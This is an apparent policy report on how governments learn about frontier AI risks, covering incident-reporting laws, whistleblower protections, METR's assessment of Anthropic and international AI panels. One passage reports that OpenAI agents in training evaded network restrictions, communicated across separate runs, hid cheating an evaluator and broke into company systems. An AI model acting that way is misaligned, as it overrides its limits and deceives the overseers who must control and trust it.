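The engineer in the earlier example, who found the flaw in water companies' software, would not have an incident to report either, because she discovered the dangerous ability in a test and nobody has yet used it. California might learn about the finding from the company's quarterly summary or its report at release, but both could arrive too late to repair the pumps. In Europe, companies that signed the code of practice must give the AI Office a report on a model's risks around the time they release it.

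### Whether the recipients can check what they receive

California's Office of Emergency Services mostly deals with fires, floods and earthquakes. It also houses the state's cybersecurity centre, whose bulletin on Claude Mythos relied on what Anthropic had reported about the model. SB 53 does not give the office power to inspect models. It instead bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk and lets the state's attorney general seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. To win a case, the attorney general would first have to find out that the statement was false.

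New York's Department of Financial Services has more relevant experience. Since 2017 it has required banks and insurers to report serious cyber incidents within 72 hours, so it knows how to handle urgent reports from reluctant companies. It would still need AI specialists to judge whether a developer's account of a model's behaviour is plausible.

The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers, because it can demand documents and evaluate the model itself. It can also impose much larger fines. A fine of 3% of turnover would be $300 million for a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue, while New York's maximum for a first violation is $1 million. But the office has difficulty recruiting specialists, which limits how many reports it can check thoroughly.

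Illinois's audits could reveal what companies leave out of their reports, since auditors can examine a company's records instead of relying on its summary. How well this works will depend partly on who chooses and pays the auditors. Companies hire and pay their own financial auditors, some of whom have overlooked serious fraud at important clients.

### Employees who speak up

An employee can tell officials what the company has left out, but may be penalised for it. In May 2024, the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to agree never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised and said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares. The company then released former employees from the terms.

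A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). It pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal activity, but many of the dangers that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

SB 53 partly fixes this. It protects an employee who reasonably believes that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk, even if nobody has broken the law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it. But the protection covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who trains models and discovers a danger may not qualify. The employee must also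 take the concern to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company, so the law does not protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

The EU's whistleblower directive, which has applied to breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, including, in some circumstances, those who go public. But it covers only breaches of the law, so it is less useful to someone warning of a danger that the AI Act doesn't address.

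### METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic is the best recent example of an outsider learning a lot from an AI company, though little of what an outsider learns may reach the public. METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It interviewed Anthropic's employees about fifteen times and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. METR didn't ask to try the unreleased models, so the assessment was more like an audit than the hands-on testing government institutes do.

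The main question was how much AI had accelerated Anthropic's research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) summarises it, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects overall progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is a plausible cause.

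In its public August report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a less definite private version. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that in this version Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

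Anthropic's public "not yet" may have been its honest best guess, since the company thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. But an official who read only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to the threshold or how uncertain the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

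METR had found problems in the same part of Anthropic's reporting before. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a survey about how people used the models, and METR criticised the sample size and how the questions were framed.

METR's own estimate, that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, came partly from a score that combines many benchmarks. The score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding period, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. One explanation is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was.

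METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. If progress has exactly doubled, it would be about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's contribution. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR gave this little weight. The two figures can differ because an engineer who writes code 12 times faster may still have to wait a week for a training run.

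Readers can't fully check any of this. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The redactions included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of what might slow the research down. Public releases are a poor substitute for this evidence. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at released models could argue that nothing had changed except for a jump at Mythos, but that the scores of internal models make this hard to believe.

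The terms of access had nevertheless improved. For an earlier, smaller review, Anthropic could veto publication altogether, although it redacted nothing, according to *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). In the November assessment, METR could state when Anthropic had used its redaction rights and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material, so readers can at least tell which conclusions they must take on trust.

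In the week METR published its assessment, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, thought the company had already met it. On 10 November, Anthropic confirmed in an amended filing that it had met the threshold, citing what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

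Officials should probably pay more attention to such filings. Securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors, so an admission to shareholders may be more precise than one to the public. Lawyers also tend to list every conceivable risk in these documents, so a specific statement about a threshold is more informative than a general warning that AI could be dangerous.

### Reasons to heed a company's warning

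On 12 September, two months before that admission, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a much more general warning. He said that without more work on safeguards, a swarm of AI agents could be capable of seizing control of the internet within six to twelve months (Veiga (2026), in *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity*). He proposed a plan for companies and governments, and called for the industry to slow the development of its most powerful models (Koopman (2026), in *Anthropic boss warns AI could 'outrun our ability' to control it*).

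Anthropic had information that governments lacked about how its unreleased models performed and how customers tried to misuse the released ones. Veiga reports that in the same month the company disclosed that it had blocked attempts to use its models for cyberattacks, surveillance and research that could have led to biological weapons. METR's later assessment also supports part of Amodei's warning, because his main concern was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI.

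The warning also seems to go against Anthropic's commercial interest. A company that sells AI has a reason not to tell customers that AI might take over the internet, and a slowdown could cost it revenue. Courts sometimes accept a statement as evidence because it would have damaged the person who made it, on the theory that people seldom invent such statements.

A company that paused alone could lose its position to competitors, but an industry-wide slowdown would let the leading companies keep their lead while spending less. Amodei's call for a slowdown is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than a unilateral pause would have been. The fear may still be sincere, since a company worried about a race has good reason to ask everyone to slow down together.

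Two former Anthropic safety researchers had publicly complained days earlier that threats to humanity's survival were getting too little attention. Because they no longer had the company's products to sell, their agreement makes it harder to dismiss the warning as marketing, though they may have had other motives and probably shared many of their former colleagues' assumptions.

### Reasons for doubt

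A frightening forecast is also good publicity, because it implies that the company's products are extraordinarily powerful. Amodei's forecast was hard to disprove, too. If no swarm takes over the internet by September 2027, he could reply that safeguards prevented it or that he had only said it might happen.

A warning can also lead to rules that hurt a company's rivals more than the company. Anthropic employs safety researchers and lawyers, so a licensing system would burden it less than it would burden a start-up. Limits on downloadable models would mostly hurt the companies that release them, many of which are Chinese. Anthropic has long supported restricting the sale of advanced chips to China. Chatham House's *Is AI really getting out of control?* (2026) therefore argues that governments should take the warning seriously without using it as an excuse to entrench American labs or escalate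 rivalry with Beijing.

This suspicion is much more justified for some proposals than for others. The laws in California and New York place their heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so they mainly burden Anthropic and its largest competitors. A rule that required small developers to buy a licence would deserve more suspicion, especially if the largest companies had helped write it.

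Companies also reassure governments when it suits them. TIME reported in 2023 that OpenAI had argued to European officials in 2022 that the AI Act should not treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as high-risk. OpenAI's leaders were publicly urging regulation of AI at the time. The company replied that policymakers had asked for its comments and that it supported the Act's goals. A company may sincerely want regulation and still object to most of the rules that would apply to its own products.

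Anthropic's statements in 2026 follow a similar pattern. Its August report was reassuring about a threshold that had consequences for the company, while its September warning was alarming about the whole industry. Officials can learn more from a company's warning by asking for specifics, such as the internal test result behind it, the date of that result and what the company has changed because of it. A company that fears a takeover of the internet within a year should be willing to share these details in private.

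### Capture by money, culture and control of information

Regulatory capture happens when public decisions come to serve the industry that officials are supposed to oversee. In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues asked 17 AI policy experts how companies influence American policy. Fifteen mentioned setting the agenda, 13 advocacy, nine managing information, and seven cultural influence through status. The experts' impressions don't establish how often companies succeed, but they suggest that direct lobbying is only part of the problem.

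Money is the easiest kind of influence to see. Leading the Future, a political fund, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In November it chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target. In December the state's governor signed the Act after negotiating changes that cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million and brought the text much closer to California's law.

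The sequence is suspicious but doesn't prove that money weakened the Act. The fund's backers say they want one national set of rules instead of a different one in each state, and copying California's text did make compliance simpler. Some industry money also helps the cause of regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI safeguards. But this means candidates on both sides may depend on money from AI companies.

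Cultural capture can happen without payment. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, the legal scholar James Kwak argues that regulators came to share the financial industry's views because they identified with its people, admired their status and knew them socially. This is more likely in AI because there are so few experts. METR disclosed that one member of its team at Anthropic had discussed a job there, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

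METR's conclusions were unflattering to Anthropic, so there is no sign that the job offer influenced them. The usual defence of such ties is also a good one, since people who could never get a job at a frontier company may not understand its models well enough to evaluate them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise and independence as requirements, and includes a rule that evaluators should not own shares in the company. That rule addresses financial bias but does much less to prevent bias from friendship or admiration.

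The evidence is strongest for control of information. Anthropic could refuse individual requests from METR, and midway through the assessment it dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not reached any conclusion on this, so outsiders cannot tell whether the answer would have been embarrassing. METR also acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies. An evaluator could therefore become more cautious to keep its access, without anyone asking it to.

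Anthropic says it can't publish everything because some details would help malicious users or are commercially sensitive. It said the redactions targeted information that could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety policy, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The concern about helping competitors is reasonable, particularly if the danger is that AI research is already moving too fast.

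It is a much better reason to keep the evidence from competitors than from governments. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress subpoena Anthropic and read the full assessment. Legislators could do this in a closed session, as they do with intelligence reports, though they would risk leaks and would need staff able to understand the assessment. SB 53 already requires developers that redact their published safety documents to keep the unredacted versions for five years, so at least some of the evidence will still exist if officials ask for it.

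## International scientific panels on AI

Two international bodies, the team behind the International AI Safety Report and the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, try to review the evidence on AI and judge which of it is reliable. A legislator could learn a lot from METR's full assessment of Anthropic, but it covers only one company in one autumn. To compare it with the rest of the evidence, she would need others to read and assess thousands of papers, company documents and incident reports.

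### How a panel turns research into advice

A panel's mandate sets what it may assess. The safety report covers general-purpose AI and, since its 2026 edition, only "emerging risks", which arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered, partly to complement the UN panel. That panel assesses benefits as well as risks, in areas from farming to child safety. However, the General Assembly barred it from assessing military AI, so it can cover biological and chemical weapons only in part.

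For the safety report, 29 countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated one person to an advisory panel, while a separate team of more than 30 people wrote the text. The UN panel's 40 members do the writing themselves. They come from 37 countries, with two each from the United States, China and Germany, and serve in a personal capacity for three years.

The safety report's writers send early drafts to specialists. They then send a combined draft to the advisory panel, to a group of senior researchers, and to reviewers from civil society and companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. The writers decide which comments to accept.

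The UN panel worked much faster. It first met in March 2026 and released its preliminary report on 1 July. Co-chair Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist, told reporters at a UN briefing that the members wrote it in about a month and a half. They met in person for three days and online more than 60 times, but waited until afterwards to consult outside experts more widely.

Both bodies look for consensus. The rules in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* (2024) require authors to explain where and why experts disagree, and allow them to note dissenting views if differences remain. The UN panel must also document disagreements. Its preliminary report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point.

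### Who appoints, who pays and who has the final say

The Star's *AI development cannot be left to market whim, UN experts warn* (2024) reports that UN advisers called for an AI panel modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). The General Assembly created a panel a year later, but it gives governments much less control than the IPCC does.

| | International AI Safety Report | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
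|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the experts | Britain commissioned the chair; governments and international bodies nominate the advisers | The UN General Assembly appoints all 40 members | Governments nominate authors; a board of scientists that governments elect selects them |
| Who pays | Largely Britain, judging by its share of the secretariat | Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a philanthropic fund | Governments, mostly through voluntary contributions |
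| Who has the final say | The chair | The members | Governments for the summary, authors for the chapters |
| Time between full reports | About a year | A year, under its mandate | Six to seven years |

No government can veto either AI report. Britain can still influence the safety report, because UK AISI supplies nine of the 14 people in the report's secretariat. The other five work for Mila, the Canadian institute that Bengio founded.

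The UN panel's secretariat was contentious from the start. Tony Oweke writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that UN agencies compete for money and mandates, and that governments did not want the UN's digital technology office to run the secretariat alone. That office now coordinates the secretariat, which includes staff from other agencies. Oweke represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in the negotiations, so he has a stake in this account.

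The United Nations panel's preliminary report calls a UN-based platform for talks between developers, governments and scientists "one promising option". This may be right, but UN officials would also want to read it. As a safeguard, the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content.

Oweke also notes that four of the 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. These members know things that academics don't, but some of the panel's most important findings are about companies like their employers.

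### Why neither body recommends policy

The night before the UN panel's launch, the US government restored access to the Anthropic models it had blocked. A journalist at the launch asked why the panel had not recommended an international body to test models before release. Bengio replied that making recommendations wasn't the panel's role. He argued that mixing facts with preferences distorts the facts, and cited political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries. He also thought recommendations would politicise the panel's work. Policy belongs to a separate UN forum, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Ressa added that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it avoids recommendations.

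The panel doesn't always keep to its mandate. Its preliminary report in effect makes a recommendation when it describes a move from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it as "the most urgent governance shift required". The panel's September follow-up, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, comes closer to the mandate by reviewing practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments to consider.

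### What they conclude about safeguards and governance

Both bodies find that AI capabilities are improving faster than the methods for managing their risks, that tests before release are becoming less reliable, and that developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it.

Bengio and colleagues are slightly more positive about technical safeguards. They find that it is now harder for attackers to get harmful answers from models, though some still succeed by rephrasing a request or splitting it into small steps. They favour layering several safeguards, so that one can catch what another misses. The UN panel says developers are better able to prevent misuse of closed models than of any other kind, but that this ability is "currently insufficient". It says they have almost no ability to prevent misuse of downloadable models.

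Bengio and colleagues report that 12 companies published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025 and that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law. The UN panel counts more than 40 types of governance instrument, from laws to codes of ethics. It finds that they are fragmented, mostly operate at company level and rarely include any measure of whether they work. This is one of the panel's most useful findings for a minister, because it means that a long list of AI policies is weak evidence that a government is prepared.

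The UN panel also identifies problems that a report on frontier risks would leave out. Machine translation into Tigrinya, a language that 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and, in information for patients, replaced the antibiotics they had received with intravenous insecticides. A health ministry may need to know about such translation errors more urgently than about recursive self-improvement.

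The biggest apparent difference is on loss of control. In February, Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks". In September, the UN panel concluded that the three conditions for losing control had all been present in a real system: a goal that conflicts with what people intended, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it (United Nations, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026)).

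The evidence had changed in between. From May to July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around network restrictions, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, and tried to hide that they had cheated an evaluator. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems.

The two assessments also define loss of control differently. Bengio and colleagues define it as AI operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining control. The UN panel's definition requires only that people can't reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An incident that OpenAI eventually stopped could meet the UN panel's definition but not the one Bengio and colleagues use. An official who compared only the headlines would think the danger had grown more than the two assessments show.

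### What the climate panel does differently

The IPCC's authors write long chapters and a short summary for policymakers. Governments comment on the drafts, then meet the authors to approve the summary line by line. Each line needs consensus, so one government can delay a sentence, but the authors can refuse wording that contradicts the chapters.

Line-by-line approval makes it awkward for a government to dispute a summary later, since its own delegates agreed to the text. It also lets governments remove what embarrasses them. In Berlin in 2014, they cut figures showing countries' emissions by income group from a summary, although the figures stayed in the underlying report. Oweke writes that approval has become harder as climate change has become more politicised.

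The IPCC also defines its terms for probability. "Likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. A separate scale rates confidence from very low to very high, based on how good the evidence is and how consistent it is. The UN panel warns that the gap between AI capabilities and risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but a reader can't tell whether "may" means one chance in ten or one in ten thousand.

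Government approval would work badly for AI reports. Even if AI time horizons doubled only every seven months, they would grow more than a thousandfold during a six-year cycle, and governments could weaken findings about their own AI industries. Defined terms such as "low confidence" would be easy for the AI panels to adopt. They wouldn't make up for missing evidence, but they would help officials judge how much to rely on a finding.

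### Results that age within months

The 2026 safety report appeared in February and covers evidence published before December 2025. Its summary of AI hacking cited a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the flaws in real software. That summary was soon out of date, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos two months after the report appeared.

The safety report's team addresses this problem mainly through interim updates. It published two after the January 2025 edition, in October and November. The second was *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025). The updates were shorter than the full report and quicker to produce, but governments still waited nine months for the first. Updates would help more if the team issued them when something important happened.

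The UN panel published its first thematic brief on 21 September, about two months after the OpenAI incident. It drew on company disclosures and an investigation by METR instead of waiting for academic papers. The panel issued the brief unedited and promised to post corrected versions. Oweke cautions that such briefs get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. That seems an acceptable tradeoff if readers know which kind of document they are reading.

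Publishing more often doesn't speed up the underlying research, though. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take a year or two, during which AI keeps improving. However often it publishes, a panel also can't summarise evidence that companies keep private, such as the evidence Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

Some of the UN panel's own sources are also too old for its subject. The panel cites one paper from 2015 for its finding that reliable methods of controlling highly autonomous AI remain underdeveloped. The finding is almost certainly right, but that paper can't show what researchers had achieved by 2026.

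The best arrangement for AI is probably a full report each year, with thorough outside review, plus short briefs after major events. Each finding should include the date of its evidence. Neither body has yet shown that it can sustain this for several years.

### Caution and overlap

Ressa described the UN panel's findings as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". She explained that the panel moved towards the centre to get 40 people to agree, and that the most contested findings needed the most evidence and negotiation. This protects governments from one member's pet theory, but it also means the panel may say least about the dangers that experts disagree on most, including the worst ones.

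Suppose 10 of the 40 members put the chance of some disaster at 10% and the other 30 put it at 0.1%. The average is about 2.6%, high enough to belong in a national risk register. But the only statement all 40 could accept might be that nobody has a reliable estimate. The September brief says much the same about human extinction and similar outcomes. The panel could publish the range of its members' estimates, without names, alongside the agreed text. The 2026 safety report takes a small step in this direction by including forecasts and four OECD scenarios for AI progress up to 2030.

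Having two bodies may reduce the danger of missing something less than it seems to, because they share people. Bengio chairs the safety report and co-chairs the UN panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers to the 2026 safety report. While the UN was still planning its panel, the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that there had been surprisingly little public discussion of how such efforts should fit together. The two bodies have since divided the subjects between them.

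The two bodies also share evidence. The UN panel's preliminary report lists the safety report twice in its references and relies on it for its points about companies' control of safety information, the evidence dilemma and weak governance. A minister shouldn't count the two bodies' agreement on these points as two independent opinions.

Bengio's role has advantages, because he is one of the most cited computer scientists in the world and can stop the two teams from duplicating work. But he has publicly warned of catastrophic risks for years, and he founded LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. When he says that the OpenAI incident "raises serious questions about the way AI agents are currently trained", he is also describing the reason LawZero exists. This doesn't make him wrong, and dozens of colleagues can challenge him. Still, agreement between the two bodies would be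 more convincing if someone else chaired one of them.

### Disputes over which risks to study

The UN panel's preliminary report listed likely subjects for its briefs, including the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of governance. The panel's first brief was instead about loss of control. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) questions that choice. Virginia Dignum had served on the UN advisory group that proposed the panel.

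They argue that OpenAI set its agents up to take harmful shortcuts by giving them a fixed goal, removing the legitimate ways of reaching it and enforcing its rules weakly. They see the incident as a failure of security and corporate conduct, which governments can address through liability law without settling any argument about human extinction. They also object to language that attributes motives to software, such as a passage describing agents that "willingly took the risk" of losing a reward to benefit other agents.

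The objection about language is fair. The brief explains that words like "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but "willingly" implies more than that. The larger argument is weaker because the two explanations are compatible. A company can be negligent in containing an agent and also have trained it in a way that makes it likely to cheat. The panel itself called neglected cybersecurity the immediate lesson. It also discussed liability, noting that courts may struggle to establish what caused the harm and that losses could exceed what one firm can pay.

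In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (2026), Eryk Salvaggio similarly criticizes the preliminary report for defining AI as systems that "perceive, learn and act" without mentioning the people who build and train them. He worries that governments will copy this omission into policy. As he acknowledges, the report elsewhere attributes harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. It also notes that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. His concern therefore applies more to legislators who borrow only the definition than to those who read the whole report.

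### The United States and China

The General Assembly approved the UN panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and China and Russia voted in favour, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026). The American vote was consistent with the policy White House science director Michael Kratsios had described to the UN Security Council in September 2025, when he said the United States rejected attempts by international bodies to take central control of AI. The panel can't make rules, let alone control AI centrally, but the administration may have feared that its findings would become the basis for rules.

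China, which has proposed its own world organisation for AI cooperation, has less to lose from the UN panel. Supporting the panel helps China present itself as a partner to developing countries. The panel also places few demands on Chinese companies because it can't inspect anyone's models.

The safety report has a similar gap. China nominated an adviser to the 2026 edition, but the United States did not. The companies that reviewed the draft included Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, but none of the leading Chinese developers. Individual researchers from both countries contributed.

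American opposition matters more than a single vote usually would, because the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest known AI clusters. If US officials ignore both reports, the findings will have little effect on the government with the most power over frontier developers.

### Whether any government acted on a report

Governments seldom say that a report changed their minds, so outsiders have to infer its influence from documents and dates. In October 2018, for example, the IPCC published a special report on limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Within days, the British government asked its Climate Change Committee whether to tighten the national emissions target. In May 2019 the committee recommended net zero by 2050, and Parliament made that target law in June. The IPCC supplied the science, but a national adviser had to turn it into a proposal that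 ministers could adopt.

The closest comparable chain for AI is in California. In June 2025, an expert group commissioned by the state's governor cited the first safety report in its advice on frontier AI, and legislators drew on the group's work when they wrote SB 53. This link is much looser, because the group also cited many other sources and California was already debating AI bills before the safety report appeared.

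Official endorsements are weaker evidence. The Australian Government's *International AI safety report 2026* web page summarises the report and names the country's adviser, Liming Zhu, but doesn't connect the report to any decision. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords, which shows only that the report reached them.

The UN panel had little chance to influence the first Global Dialogue, which met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Governments had received the preliminary report only five days earlier, when most would already have settled what their delegates could agree to. More than 30 panel members planned to attend, so they could explain their findings in person. The dialogue cannot bind anyone. A later policy change would be good evidence of the panel's influence only if a government cited a specific finding and had previously planned to do something else.

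The panel's first full report, due in 2027, will be a fairer test if governments receive it early enough to study it. Governments will also need a domestic body to do what the Climate Change Committee did in Britain. A national AI testing institute could do part of that work, but UK AISI and CAISI mainly evaluate models, and many countries have no such institute.

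## How independent researchers reach policymakers

Researchers at universities and non-profits have no formal role in government, so they have to find other ways to reach policymakers. They mostly use eight channels, which are useful at different stages of a decision.

| Channel | Who usually starts it | When it counts most |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter | Researchers or campaigners | Before officials are paying attention |
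| Private briefing | Researchers or campaigners | While a legislator is deciding whether to take up an issue |
| Think-tank paper | A think tank or its funder | When officials are looking for options |
| Advisory committee | A government | Before anyone drafts a law |
| Fellowship | A charity or scientific society, with an office willing to host | Throughout, including drafting |
| Written consultation | A ministry or regulator | When officials have a plan they can still change |
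| Testimony | A legislative committee | While legislators examine a problem or a bill |
| Draft bill | Campaigners, with a legislator as sponsor | When a legislator is ready to act |

### Waiting for an invitation

Committees choose their witnesses, so people whom members or their staff already know are more likely to testify. ControlAI, a non-profit that wants to ban superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), spent months briefing Canadian lawmakers. Andrea's *ControlAI 2025 Impact Report* credits this work with a series of hearings on AI risk in Canada's Parliament. The witnesses included two people from ControlAI and several researchers who share its fears, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The hearings are the documented outcome, and they have not led to any ban in Canada.

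Anyone can answer a written consultation, but the answer may go unread. In early 2025, the White House asked the public what its AI Action Plan should contain and received more than 10,000 comments. It published the plan about four months after the deadline, so staff would have had to read roughly 100 comments every working day to read them all. The plan didn't show which comments had influenced it. Von Knebel warns that regulators short of time may struggle to tell good submissions from bad ones and end up ignoring most of them. Companies can also fund groups that pose as grassroots campaigns.

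Advisory committees give researchers more time to explain their views. They are cheap and quick to set up, but governments can pack them with allies or ignore their advice. California's expert group on frontier AI was unusually well timed. Governor Gavin Newsom announced it in 2024 as he vetoed an AI safety bill, when legislators needed to know what kind of bill he might sign. They drew on the group's report to write SB 53, which he signed in 2025.

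### Starting without one

Researchers can use open letters to reach policymakers without being invited to advise them. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute published a letter asking AI developers to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Tens of thousands of people signed it, but no leading developer paused. Two months later, many AI scientists and company leaders signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. It proposed no specific action, but campaigners still use it to lobby politicians. ControlAI cites it in the first line of the statement it asks British lawmakers to sign.

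Briefings can look more influential than they are. In July 2026, Oxford researchers took part in Evidence Week, an annual event in Westminster where researchers give MPs and peers short briefings (Wymes, 2026, *What Evidence Week Taught Us About Engaging with Parliament*). The Oxford group warned that Britain could not rely on continued access to the most advanced AI. The next day, a House of Commons committee published a report with very similar conclusions, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament* (2026). The committee must have finished writing the report before the briefing. The researchers may have influenced the committee earlier, or both may have been reacting to the same events, such as the American export controls on Anthropic's models.

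A think-tank paper can give legislators a figure to debate, but they don't have to accept it. The bill that had made the most progress by July 2026 authorised less than a quarter of what IFP thought the US testing centre needed, because of a spending ceiling that better research could not have raised.

Drafting a bill for a legislator saves them much of the work of proposing one. ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, which the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced in September 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill would ban AI systems that could seriously damage national security by disabling or getting around human authorities, make developing them a crime, and oblige the government to seek a worldwide ban. Stan (2026) reports in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and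 peers asked Prime Minister Burnham to support the bill, but the government said it was not the right approach. Bills from individual MPs very rarely become law without government support. Perrigo (2026) describes a parallel effort in the United States in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. A ban there would have to pass a Congress whose Republican majority favours AI development.

An amendment can have better prospects because it attaches to a bill that the government already wants to pass. In March 2026, Sobel tabled an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, which would have let a minister order data centres or AI systems to be shut down in an emergency. Ministers still lacked this power in November, so the amendment had evidently not succeeded.

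### Experiments on persuading policymakers

None of these cases can show what changed a policymaker's mind, because nobody knows what would have happened without the letter or briefing. Randomised experiments can measure a message's effect by comparing policymakers who receive it with similar ones who don't.

*Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-Setting* (Schiff and Schiff, 2023) reports the most relevant experiment, which is about AI. In late 2021, the researchers worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, such as how police wrongly arrested Robert Williams because of a facial recognition error. Others offered expert information with fact sheets. A comparison group received only a description of the think tank. The researchers counted who clicked on the links, registered for a webinar or attended it.

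Expert information raised legislators' engagement by 28% relative to the comparison group, and stories raised it by 34%. The researchers judged the two equally effective. If 3% of the comparison group had engaged, for example, the figures would be about 3.8% for expert information and 4% for stories. Legislators were as interested in AI's ethical problems as in economic competition.

A click doesn't prove that anyone read the fact sheet, and it may have been an aide who clicked. Someone who attends a webinar may misunderstand it, disagree with it or forget it before the next vote. Researchers can therefore learn from the experiment how to get a legislator's attention, which they need, but not how to change a law.

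*Lawmakers Use of Scientific Evidence Can Be Improved*, by Crowley, Scott and colleagues, reports a 2019 trial that measured outcomes closer to lawmaking. The trial involved 96 congressional offices and 226 researchers, and focused on child and family policy. The trial's staff asked each office in the treatment group what it needed to know, then arranged meetings with researchers they had trained to work with legislators. The other offices received publicly available research resources.

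Over the next six months, treatment offices were 23% more likely than comparison offices to introduce a bill on children or families that referred to research. They also rated research 7% more highly as a way of understanding issues, but no more highly as a direct basis for policy. The measure of research use was generous, since a bill could qualify by calling for a new study. The trial didn't measure whether the bills passed or whether citing research improved them.

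The strongest evidence that research can change policy comes from Brazil. In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) invited about half of 1,818 mayors at a convention to a 45-minute session on letters reminding people to pay their taxes. Of those invited, 37.9% attended. The presenter described trials in which such letters had increased payment. The researchers telephoned the municipalities 15 to 24 months later to ask whether they used reminders.

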